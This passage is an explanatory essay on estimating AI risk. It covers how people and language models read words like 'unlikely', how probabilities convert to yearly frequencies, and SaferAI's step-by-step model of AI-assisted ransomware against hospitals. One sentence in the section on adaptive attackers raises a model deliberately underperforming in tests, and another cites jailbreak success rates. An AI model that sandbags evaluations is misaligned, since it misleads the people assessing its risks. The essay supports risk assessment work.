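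All these studies measure disagreement in percentage points, which makes words for low probabilities look clearer than they are. In the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, an online survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 5% for "almost no chance" and from 65% to 75% for "likely", ranges of four and ten points. But expected harm is proportional to probability, so the ratio between readings matters. Reading "likely" as 75% instead of 65% raises the estimate of expected harm by only 15%, while reading "almost no chance" as 5% instead of 1% makes it five times as large.

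### Two assessors, one word

Suppose two assessors consider whether criminals using AI will shut down a regional hospital network in the next five years. Both write "unlikely", but one means 5% and the other means 25%. A 20-point gap like this was not unusual among Wintle's participants.

The first assessor's 5% matches the earlier figures of about 0.01 shutdowns and €0.5 million of expected harm a year. At a steady rate, the second assessor's 25% corresponds to −ln(1 − 0.25)/5, or about 0.058 shutdowns and €2.9 million of expected harm a year. Suppose a safeguard costing €1 million a year would halve the rate. By the first assessor's estimate, it would save only about €0.26 million a year and should be rejected, but by the second's it would save about €1.4 million and should be bought. If the hospital's risk threshold is 10% over five years, the first assessor would place the network within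 it, while the second would place it far outside.

Their report will say that both assessors independently rated the scenario "unlikely", and a reader will find this reassuring. The assessors also lose the chance to learn from each other. The one who meant 25% may know of a recent attack that the other doesn't. If they had exchanged numbers, they would have asked why the numbers differed.

### Why "possible" and negative words vary most

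Kent thought people used "possible" in two ways. Strictly, it covers everything that is neither certain nor impossible. In conversation, it often means a low probability, under 40%, 30% or 20%. Someone who takes it strictly and has to name one number may well choose 50%, the middle of the range, while someone who takes it conversationally will choose a much lower number. That would explain why Spedden and Ryan found almost nobody near the mean. It also fits the averages they list from earlier studies, which range from 27% to 55% for "possible" but only from 62% to 80% for "probable".

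"Possible" may not express a probability. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, asked people not for percentages but for the outcomes they naturally associate with such words. As the title indicates, people connect "possible" with the top of a range. An assessor who writes "it is possible that the attack will close forty hospitals" may be describing the worst case, with no view on how probable it is. Kent wanted to reserve the word for events whose odds nobody could state, and he forbade colleagues to strengthen it with adjectives like "serious".

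People disagree more about the meaning of negative wordings such as "unlikely" and "improbable" than about their positive counterparts. Wintle's study found this for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and earlier work by Smithson and colleagues had found the same. Wintle and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that "likely" draws readers' attention to reasons why the event would happen, while "unlikely" draws it to the event not happening without saying what would happen instead, which leaves them less to base a number on. The second is that people may get less practice with unlikely events, because things that happen are easier to notice than things that don't.

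Whether a phrase is worded positively or negatively can change decisions even when the probability stays the same. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" it would work as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. The choice between "there is some possibility that the model helps an attacker" and "it is quite uncertain that the model helps an attacker" might similarly affect a release decision, although nobody seems to have tested this.

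Negative words are hard to avoid in AI risk assessment, because assessors think most severe harms will probably not happen.

### Severity and base rates

The number a reader attaches to a word also depends on the event it describes. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, studied this with medical conditions. In one experiment, which Patt and Schrag (2003) describe in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, a doctor used phrases such as "slight chance" about warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer, and participants estimated the number the doctor had in mind. Their estimates for the same phrase changed with the condition. Weber and Hilton traced the changes to how severe the condition seemed and how common people thought it was (its base rate). They also found strong effects of context that neither factor explained.

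Readers attach a higher number to the same likelihood word when the event has a higher base rate. Wallsten and colleagues (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, gave students pairs of forecasts that differed only in how probable the event was to begin with. They also had professional weather forecasters judge forecasts about medical situations. The effect was strong for neutral words such as "possible" and for words above neutral such as "usually". It is reasonable to interpret a vague word using what one already knows about the event, but two readers who know different things will then interpret it differently.

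Readers also infer a higher probability from the same word when the outcome is severe. Wintle and colleagues cite Harris and Corner's *Communicating environmental risks* (2011) as further evidence that readers' estimates depend on severity. *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains* (Harris, Kau and Liefgreen, 2024) adds that writers choose a stronger word for a given number when the outcome is severe. The two effects can compound as a message passes from person to person. For example, a tester who thinks a severe harm has a 10% chance might write "unlikely" where she would have written "very unlikely" about a minor one. A manager reads "unlikely" as 25% and tells the board that the harm is "a real possibility", which a board member takes to mean 40%, four times the tester's estimate.

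If assessors choose a higher likelihood word because a harm is severe, severity raises the harm's rating on both axes of a risk matrix and is counted twice.

For catastrophes that have never happened, severity should raise the probability a reader assigns to "unlikely", and the lack of precedent should lower it. Nobody can predict which effect will be larger, and it may differ from reader to reader. A developer who calls both routine AI fraud and an engineered pandemic "unlikely" therefore can't assume that readers will assign both the same probability.

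Some evidence suggests that context matters less than this. Wark also tested some of his expressions in sentences from intelligence documents, and the most common answers stayed within ten points of those for the expressions alone. Mosteller and Youtz describe the effects of context in the literature as mild. Spedden and Ryan compared an earlier survey about carcinogens with studies that lacked such a frightening subject, and saw no difference in the averages. These comparisons are rough and could easily miss a shift of five points, which would matter much more for a risk of 5%, which it could double, than for one of 50%.

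Numbers reduce this problem but don't remove it. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, Windschitl and Weber gave participants numerical forecasts from experts, then asked them to rate how certain the events felt on scales without numbers. The ratings still depended on context. With a number, two readers can at least check that they have received the same forecast, even if it feels different to them.

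### The case for words

Kent called his opponents "poets", but admitted they had a strong argument that many readers are poets too, and will take only a general impression from a text however precise it is. Other defenders of words worry about false precision. If an assessor thinks about a scenario for an hour and writes "7%", the number may seem to have been calculated. "Unlikely" is quick to write, and no reader will mistake it for a measurement.

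Words may also suit some kinds of uncertainty better. In the experiments in *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, participants used words more often for uncertainty about their own knowledge or about a tendency, and numbers more often for uncertainty about a distribution. The difference shrank greatly when the researchers made all the uncertainties equally precise, so people chose words mainly because of vagueness. Much of what assessors know about AI risk is similarly vague, so "unlikely" may be an honest report of it.

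A reader can't tell whether an assessor who writes "unlikely" has a firm estimate of 20% or believes that the probability could be anything from 1% to 40%. In the second case, writing "1% to 40%" expresses the same uncertainty and gives every reader the same range. Ease of use is a better argument for words, but people can get used to numbers. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put scores out of ten beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011. Staff resisted at first because the numbers looked too scientific, but they later grew used to them and paid closer attention to the judgements behind the numbers.

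Words like "unlikely" are still useful early on, when a team needs to sort through a hundred scenarios and set aside the obviously minor ones. They become harder to justify once someone has to compare the remaining risks or check them against a limit.

### Three official tables

Several organisations have kept the words and given them official probability ranges, as Kent wanted. US intelligence agencies use the table in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), UK agencies use a "probability yardstick", and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own scale for its climate reports. The wording differs slightly, so each row below groups the nearest equivalents.

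| Term | US (ICD 203) | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest term | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: 0–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very or highly unlikely | 5–20% | 10–20% | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% | 0–33% |
| Middle term | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40–50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 55–75% | 66–100% |
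| Very or highly likely | 80–95% | 80–90% | 90–100% |
| Highest term | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95–100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

If the two assessors of the hospital network had both followed any one of the three tables, they would probably have written different words and noticed that they disagreed. A 25% chance is "unlikely" in all three. At 5%, the UK term is "remote chance" and the most specific IPCC term is "very unlikely", while in the US table 5% is the boundary between the two lowest terms.

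Assessors who followed different tables could use different words for the same probability. An assessor who thinks an event has a 15% chance would call it "very unlikely" under the US table and "unlikely" under the IPCC's. A 40% chance is "unlikely" under the US table, "a realistic possibility" under the UK's and "about as likely as not" under the IPCC's. The UK table has gaps between its categories, so it has no term for a 7% chance.

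The IPCC's ranges also overlap. Its "unlikely" extends down to zero, so an event with a 0.5% chance is "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely". Wintle and colleagues point out that readers may not realise this, and may take "likely" to stop where "very likely" begins. They think the US table's non-overlapping categories partly explain why their participants kept closer to its ranges than Budescu's participants did to the IPCC's.

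None of the three tables defines "low" or "very low", the terms in Anthropic's ratings. Adopting one of the tables would not help much with catastrophic risks, because each has only one category for the smallest probabilities. A catastrophe with a 1 in 200 chance (0.5%) and one with a 1 in 200,000 chance (0.0005%) are both a "remote chance" in the UK table and "exceptionally unlikely" in the IPCC's. The lowest category in the US table starts at 1%, so an analyst would presumably write "almost no chance" for both. Many estimates of AI catastrophe lie in this range, especially those for a single model or a single year. The first catastrophe is a thousand times as probable as the second, so if either would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 5,000 for the first and 5 for the second.

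Ordinary language has few words for this gap. Mosteller and Youtz found that adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale. If "unlikely" means 20%, then "very unlikely" means about 10% and "very, very unlikely" about 5%. At that rate an assessor would need about five "very"s to reach 1 in 200 and about fifteen to reach 1 in 200,000. Even "impossible" and "never" averaged 1% in Mosteller and Youtz's synthesis, which is twice 1 in 200.

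An organisation could invent new terms for the lowest probabilities. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for ranges as narrow as 0–1%, but their participants took "almost no chance" to mean a probability above its official range. They also warn that people may struggle to remember or distinguish more than seven verbal categories.

### How language models read the words

Language models now help write and check risk assessments. Anthropic, for example, had Claude review its August report. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested how 19 models from six developers interpret eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They asked each model ten times to give each expression a number from 0 to 100, then compared the averages with Mosteller and Youtz's figures for people.

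The models ranked the words in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest disagreement was over "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. For the other words, the models' numbers were generally somewhat higher than people's. This gap was about two points larger for negative words than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues consider that difference only suggestive. If it is real, a person who reads a model's "unlikely" will tend to underestimate the probability the model attached to it.

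The gap may be partly due to the age of the human figures, as Petridis and colleagues acknowledge. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% in Mosteller and Youtz's data and about 96% for the models. Wintle's participants in 2019, who were asked about the words on their own, gave averages of 75% and 22%, which add up to 97%. On this measure, the models are closer to the recent human figures than to the older ones.

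Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. In this "roundtrip" test, they gave the model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word stood for. If a model turned 30 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" back into 20, the error was 10. A model that always answered 50, whatever the word, would have an average error of 25.

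| Model | Average roundtrip error (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

Four of the 19 models, all small, did worse than 25. Larger models were mostly more consistent than smaller ones from the same developer. The best models' errors are small compared with the disagreements between people. But the test used whole numbers from 0 to 100, so the results don't show whether a model can distinguish 0.5% from 0.0005%. An error of 4.5 points would matter little at 50%, but it is more than four times the size of a 1% estimate.

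Asking models to explain their answers made most of them steadier but no closer to people, and increased the differences between models. It also caused some odd failures, such as GPT-5.4 nano once giving "impossible" a 90% chance after explaining its answer. Context also affects models' answers. Petridis and colleagues cite Belem and colleagues (2024), who found that models give a probability word a higher number when it is attached to a statement they judge to be true, an effect much larger than in people. When a model reviews a risk report, its own estimate of the risk may therefore affect how it interprets the developer's "unlikely".

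Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied how models use likelihood words to describe their own answers. They had models answer test questions and say how sure they were, then fitted a number to each expression so that the numbers best predicted which answers were correct. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on science questions, the number for "very likely" was 0.36, whereas people read the phrase as 0.85. The number for "almost certain" was 0.68, and people read it as 0.92.

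These results don't contradict those of Petridis and colleagues. A model can correctly estimate that people take "very likely" to mean about 85% and still write it beside answers that are often wrong, which is poor calibration rather than a misunderstanding of the phrase. The individual figures also look unreliable. "Likely" came out at exactly zero, probably because GPT-4o rarely used the word in the sample, since it is hard to believe that the model was wrong every time it did. Duan and colleagues warn that the values for rare expressions are unstable, and they smooth them to compensate.

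If a model drafts the likelihood ratings in an assessment, its developer can find out in a few minutes what number the model attaches to "unlikely". But the developer needs a record of outcomes to check how often the harms rated unlikely happen, and no such record exists for the most severe harms.

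## How is a yearly frequency estimated for a harm with little or no history?

An assessor can estimate the yearly frequency of a common harm by counting the events and dividing by the number of years. If the harm has never happened, she has to estimate its frequency from an expert's probability, the length of time without an event, or the frequencies of the smaller events that would have to come first.

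### From a probability to a frequency

Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that criminals using AI will shut down the hospital network within five years, while the hospital's limit is in events per year. Dividing 10% by five gives 0.02 a year, which is nearly right. To get the exact figure, cut the period of T years into n short slices. If events occur at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of an event in any one slice is about λT/n. If the slices are also independent of each other, the chance of getting through all of them without an event is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λT) as the slices get shorter. The probability of at least one event is the remainder:

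p = 1 − exp(−λT)

Solving for the rate gives λ = −ln(1 − p)/T. For 10% over five years, that is −ln(0.9)/5, or about 0.021 a year. For 90% over five years, the rate is about 0.46 a year, whereas dividing 90% by five would give 0.18.

A constant rate is hard to defend when AI capabilities are changing fast. If the rate changes from year to year, the formula still holds with the sum of the yearly rates in place of λT, but many sets of yearly rates give the same sum. For example, a 10% probability over five years is consistent with a rate that doubles every year, from 0.0034 in the first year to 0.054 in the fifth. An assessor who wrote 0.021 for every year would then overstate the first year's risk about sixfold and understate the fifth year's by more than half. It is better to ask the expert about each year separately.

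The events may also not be independent. Suppose that a successful criminal campaign shuts down ten hospital networks in the same week, and that such campaigns occur 0.01 times a year. The average is then 0.1 shutdowns a year, which the formula would convert into a 39% chance of at least one shutdown in five years. The real chance is 4.9%, because the shutdowns happen ten at a time. The assessor should apply the formula to the campaigns and treat the number of networks shut down as part of the severity.

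### Per year, per query or per model

Every frequency refers to some amount of exposure, such as a year of operation or an hour of flight. AI developers mostly have frequencies per test prompt. To convert these to yearly frequencies, they need to know how often people send such prompts.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of tests for AI models). They found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates, and that some designers present these rates as probabilities of unsafe behaviour. But the rates depend on how many prompts of each kind the designers chose to include. A model that answers 5% of the hateful requests in a test will produce hateful content in fewer than 5% of its conversations, because few people ask for it.

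Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries that are of that kind. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and with WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions:

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Exposure per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
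| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1.15 × 10⁻² |

Exposure to sexual content is about 160 times as high as exposure to hate, even though the refusal rates look fairly similar, at 81% and 95%. The model fails to refuse a request for sexual content about four times as often, and people make such requests about forty times as often. A table in the paper's main text lists the highest exposure under violence and extremism, but the appendix lists it under sexual content, which matches the multiplication. WildChat's users may not be typical, and Yu and colleagues trust only the rough sizes of the figures.

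On a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries, these rates imply about 250 answers to hateful requests a year and 42,000 to sexual ones. To get from exposure to harm, Yu and colleagues trace one example, copyright, to a financial loss. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, complied with 0.6% of copyright requests that testers had disguised with "jailbreaks", wording meant to bypass a model's safeguards. About 1% of real queries contain jailbreaks. Comparing US copyright lawsuits with takedown notices suggests that about 0.2% of alleged infringements reach court. Multiplying these rates by 3.65 million queries a year gives about 0.4 lawsuits a year. At a typical award of about $32,000, the expected cost is on the order of $10,000 a year, and a thousand times that for a platform with a million daily users. The weakest figure is the 1%, which covers jailbreaks of all kinds because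 nobody knows what share concern copyright.

The unit also matters when setting risk limits. Suppose a regulator allows each new model a 0.1% chance of ever causing a catastrophe. If developers release 50 models a year at that limit, each year's releases add an expected 0.05 catastrophes, or one for every twenty years of releases, even though every model complies. A limit per deployment has the same problem. If 10,000 companies each use a model with a limit of 0.0001 events a year, the total allowed is one event a year. A yearly limit for the whole industry would avoid this, but someone would have to divide the allowance among competitors.

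### What an empty record proves

If the yearly rate is λ, the chance of seeing no events in T years is exp(−λT). Statisticians conventionally reject any rate that would make this outcome less than 5% likely. The highest rate not rejected satisfies exp(−λT) = 0.05, so it is about 3/T.

OpenAI released ChatGPT about four years ago, at the end of 2022. Four years without an AI catastrophe rule out only rates above about 0.75 a year, or one every sixteen months. The record is still compatible with an average of one catastrophe every two years. Lowering the upper bound to 0.01 a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

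Counting queries instead of years does not lower the upper bound. Suppose people sent a trillion queries at a steady pace over those four years. The upper bound is then three catastrophes per trillion queries, which at 250 billion queries a year is again 0.75 a year. If people send another trillion queries next year alone, the upper bound for that year rises to three catastrophes. Most of the record also comes from weaker models than those now in use.

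The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. It is useful mainly as evidence against predictions of high rates. For example, if the rate were two AI-enabled biological attacks a year, the probability of four years without one would be only 0.03%. Murray and colleagues name biological weapons as an exception to the general lack of data for checking AI risk models, because the absence of recent attacks puts a ceiling on the rate.

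An empty record is much weaker evidence about a harm that everyone expects to be rare. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The probability of four years without such an epidemic would be 98.8% at the lower rate and 94.1% at the higher one. Such a record hardly favours either estimate, even though one is five times the other, so trust in these forecasts has to rest on other evidence.

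### How reactor and aircraft engineers do it

Nuclear engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. They first argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to show that meltdowns were sufficiently improbable, though almost none had occurred.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, known as WASH-1400, estimated the frequency of core damage from events that engineers could count. This kind of analysis starts with an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. If pipes of a certain kind break 0.001 times a year, and emergency cooling then fails one time in a hundred, this sequence damages the reactor core 0.00001 times a year. Adding up all the sequences gives the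 total frequency of core damage, for which the Commission later set a benchmark of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. To show from operating history alone that reactors meet this benchmark, the industry would need about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage.

Critics attacked WASH-1400's numbers, and the Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had concluded that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators were focused on, and the accident at Three Mile Island that same year developed from such faults. The study was useful for showing where the risk came from, even though its totals were in dispute.

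The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour is stricter still. Murray and colleagues convert it to one failure in 114,155 aircraft-years, but this assumes an aircraft that never lands. At 3,000 flight hours a year, it would be one in about 333,000 years. No test programme could last that long, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of components. If three systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in that hour is 10⁻⁹. The calculation is invalid if a single fault can disable all three.

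AI assessors lack much of what these calculations need. A pump can stay in service for decades, and operators can pool its failure records across many plants. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that developers lack historical data and also have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, because they train the model rather than design its parts. Developers can't look up a failure rate for a model's components, and a new model may behave differently from the one they tested.

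Touzet and colleagues compared five sectors, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probabilities with deterministic guarantees, which rule out certain events by design. AI developers can rarely offer such guarantees, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved. Until such systems exist, AI developers have to rely more heavily on risk estimates than nuclear operators do, because nuclear plants also have physical safeguards such as concrete containment buildings.

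### SaferAI's six steps

The nonprofit SaferAI has adapted the reactor method to AI. Murray and colleagues describe six steps in their methodology paper. The hospital network can illustrate these steps with invented numbers.

The first step is to choose scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possibilities for cyberattacks alone, so Murray and colleagues keep only those that are common, plausible and likely to be affected by AI. Here, organised criminals use ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

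Next, the assessors split the risk into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. They break the success probability down by the steps of an attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. An attempt succeeds only if every step does, so they multiply the steps' probabilities.

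The third step is to estimate each factor for attackers without AI, using incident reports and case studies. An expert then reviews the estimates. To test the review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert.

In the fourth step, the assessors choose a measurable indicator of AI's abilities for each factor. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues use the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

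Experts then estimate how each factor changes if attackers have an AI model that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts discuss their answers and estimate again. They assume attackers have full access to the model, so accounting for safeguards that block some attackers would require an extra factor.

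| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 | 6 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.5 | 1 |
| Getting into the network | 10% | 15% |
| Spreading through it | 25% | 30% |
| Disabling the backups | 40% | 50% |
| Keeping systems down for over a day | 50% | 60% |
| *Success per attempt* | *0.5%* | *1.35%* |
| *Shutdowns per year* | *0.01* | *0.081* |
| Damage per shutdown | €50 million | €60 million |
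| *Expected harm per year* | *€0.5 million* | *€4.9 million* |

Expected harm rises almost tenfold, even though none of the factors the experts estimated more than doubles. The chance of at least one shutdown in five years rises from 4.9% to 33%. A developer who tested only whether AI helps attackers get into the network would see their probability of getting in rise by half, and might conclude that little had changed.

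The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the experts are 90% confident that each of the seven inputs is within a factor of 1.5 of their best guess. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the 90% range for expected harm is roughly €1.7 million to €14 million a year. That is about as wide as one of the factor-of-ten bands that the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment uses. If the errors all go the same way, because an expert is optimistic or pessimistic about everything, the range widens to roughly €0.3 million to €83 million. Murray and colleagues account for an expert's consistent optimism or pessimism by drawing all the values in a given run from the same expert.

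### What the method found about cyberattacks

A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In seven of them, the best AI models of late 2025 raised expected damage above the level without AI. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, because AI can research victims and write personal emails to them. Estimated damage was even higher for a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

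The number of attackers contributed most to the increase in some scenarios, and the success rate or the damage contributed most in others. This supports estimating all four factors, because a threshold based on one ability could miss much of the increase.

In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected damage fell. Murray and colleagues suggest that unreliable AI tools might slow down skilled attackers, and that the estimation method might also have lowered the figures. Language models supplied the estimates for these scenarios, and their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those for attackers without AI. If the hospital assessor, whose median was 0.01 shutdowns a year and whose mean was 0.027, replaced her wide range with a narrow one around 0.01, her expected number would fall by more than 60% without any new information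 about AI. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI reduces those risks.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small businesses. Nine of the 43 invited experts took part, and the full model required up to 50 estimates from each, with ranges and reasons. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert's estimate of the number of attackers was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, which the expert seems to have overlooked.

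### Language models as estimators

Murray and colleagues used language models for the other eight scenarios because experts were scarce and the work was slow. To check this approach, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts and estimate the small-business scenario, which human experts had also estimated. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

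The language model also sometimes predicted that an AI that could solve a harder task would help less than one that could solve only easier tasks. That is inconsistent, because under the instructions, the more capable AI could solve the easier tasks too.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested language models on questions with known answers in *Scalable Delphi*. Fritz also co-authored the companion paper. In the Delphi method, experts estimate separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, and revise. Here, a panel of five simulated experts predicted, in a single round, how often an AI agent would succeed on a hacking benchmark, given the other agents' results. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and an average error of about 5 or 6 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20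 points. Most of the accuracy disappeared when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the models were using what they knew about them.

These questions were fairly easy, since a success rate must lie between 0% and 100% and the panel could see similar cases. Yet the panellists' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies with human experts, the panels agreed on most quantities but differed most on open-ended counts and distant projections. They traced one gap in the ransomware study to an ambiguous question, and the estimates became consistent after they reworded it.

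In both papers, language models came closest to human experts on the probabilities of individual steps. They did worst on quantities such as the numbers of attackers and attempts, which an assessor needs to turn a success probability into a yearly frequency.

### Adaptive attackers, dependent steps and omitted scenarios

Criminals, unlike failing pumps, respond to profit. If AI makes hospital attacks more profitable, more groups may join in, and hospitals that suffer losses will improve their defences. These reactions could matter as much as AI's direct effects. In the hospital example, twice as many groups would raise the frequency from 0.081 to 0.16 shutdowns a year. If the number of groups stayed the same but hospitals kept backups offline, so that attackers could disable them only 10% of the time, the frequency would fall to 0.016.

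Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they hold defences constant. They argue that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, that analysts can add defences later, and that the models will need continual updating. This reasoning is reasonable for a forecast of the next year but weak for a five-year forecast, because defenders would have time to respond.

Multiplying the average probability of each step underestimates the chance of success if the same skill helps with every step. Suppose half the groups are skilled, with a 90% chance at each of four steps, and half are novices with a 10% chance. The average is 50% per step, which gives a 6% chance of success over four steps. But the skilled groups succeed 66% of the time and the novices almost never, so the true average is 33%. Murray and colleagues address this by fixing the type of attacker in each scenario and asking experts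 for the probability of each step given success at the previous one. That solves the problem if the experts can reason this way, which is difficult when an attacker repeats the same step several times.

If a model deliberately underperforms in tests, or testers fail to bring out its full abilities, the estimates for every scenario that relies on those tests will be too low. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if they included it.

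The method also omits attacks that nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick wanted a likelihood for the unlisted scenario, N + 1, but Murray and colleagues in effect give it zero. They argue that entirely new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next twelve months, and that unknown threats need a different approach. This argument is more convincing for ordinary crime than for catastrophes, many of which would be new by definition. The method similarly leaves out rare cases of extreme damage. If one hospital attack in 200 spread across the country and cost €20 billion, it would add €100 million to the average damage per attack, twice the original average of €50 million. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such cases separately.

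Yu and colleagues discuss an argument by Dobbe, who writes on system safety, that such frequency calculations may not suit AI because its failures arise from interactions between people, institutions and software rather than from components breaking at random. They answer that the same is true of nuclear plants and aircraft. Engineers in those fields treat calculated frequencies as approximate, use them to compare orders of magnitude and find the main sources of risk, and then add safety margins. This answers the claim that AI is uniquely complex, but AI assessors still lack the component data that those engineers have.

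An assessor can instead ask experts directly for the yearly frequency, as the biorisk researchers did. Murray and colleagues concede that experts who judge a larger step as a whole may consider routes that a detailed model leaves out. Splitting the risk into parts shows where experts disagree and which defence would help most. The assessor can also do both. If the parts multiply to 0.08 shutdowns a year but the same experts say 0.5 when asked directly, they may have a route in mind that the model omits, and she can ask them what it is.

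## How far can numerical estimates of AI risk be trusted?

An assessor can multiply the probabilities of each step in an attack or ask experts to estimate a yearly rate directly, but both methods rely mostly on judgement. Critics complain that the resulting numbers are more precise than the knowledge behind them justifies. This criticism could hold for catastrophes even if it fails for everyday forecasts, because evidence that forecasters' numbers carry more information than words doesn't show that the same is true for AI catastrophes, which have never happened.

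### What rounding to words costs

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, compared numerical and verbal probabilities using forecasts about world politics. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The 1,832 people in the sample made 888,328 forecasts, all in percentages, on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

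Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. They then rounded every forecast to the midpoint of its category, as if the forecaster had used a word instead of a number, and scored it again. With three equal categories, any forecast below 33.3% became 16.7%. If rounding raised a group's score on a question from 0.160 to 0.200, they counted a 25% increase in error. They averaged these increases over the 380 questions, because thousands of forecasts on the same question are not independent evidence.

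| Categories | Average increase in error, all forecasters | Average increase in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, from the official US table | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven of equal width | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three of equal width | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two of equal width | 31.4% | 562% |

Superforecasters are the 2% of participants whom the project ranked highest each year. Their losses from rounding look enormous partly because their errors were already small. Someone who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen has a squared error of 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 16.7% makes the error about 70 times larger, though 0.028 is still a good score. On the median question, rounding to three categories raised the superforecasters' error by 55%, which better represents the typical loss.

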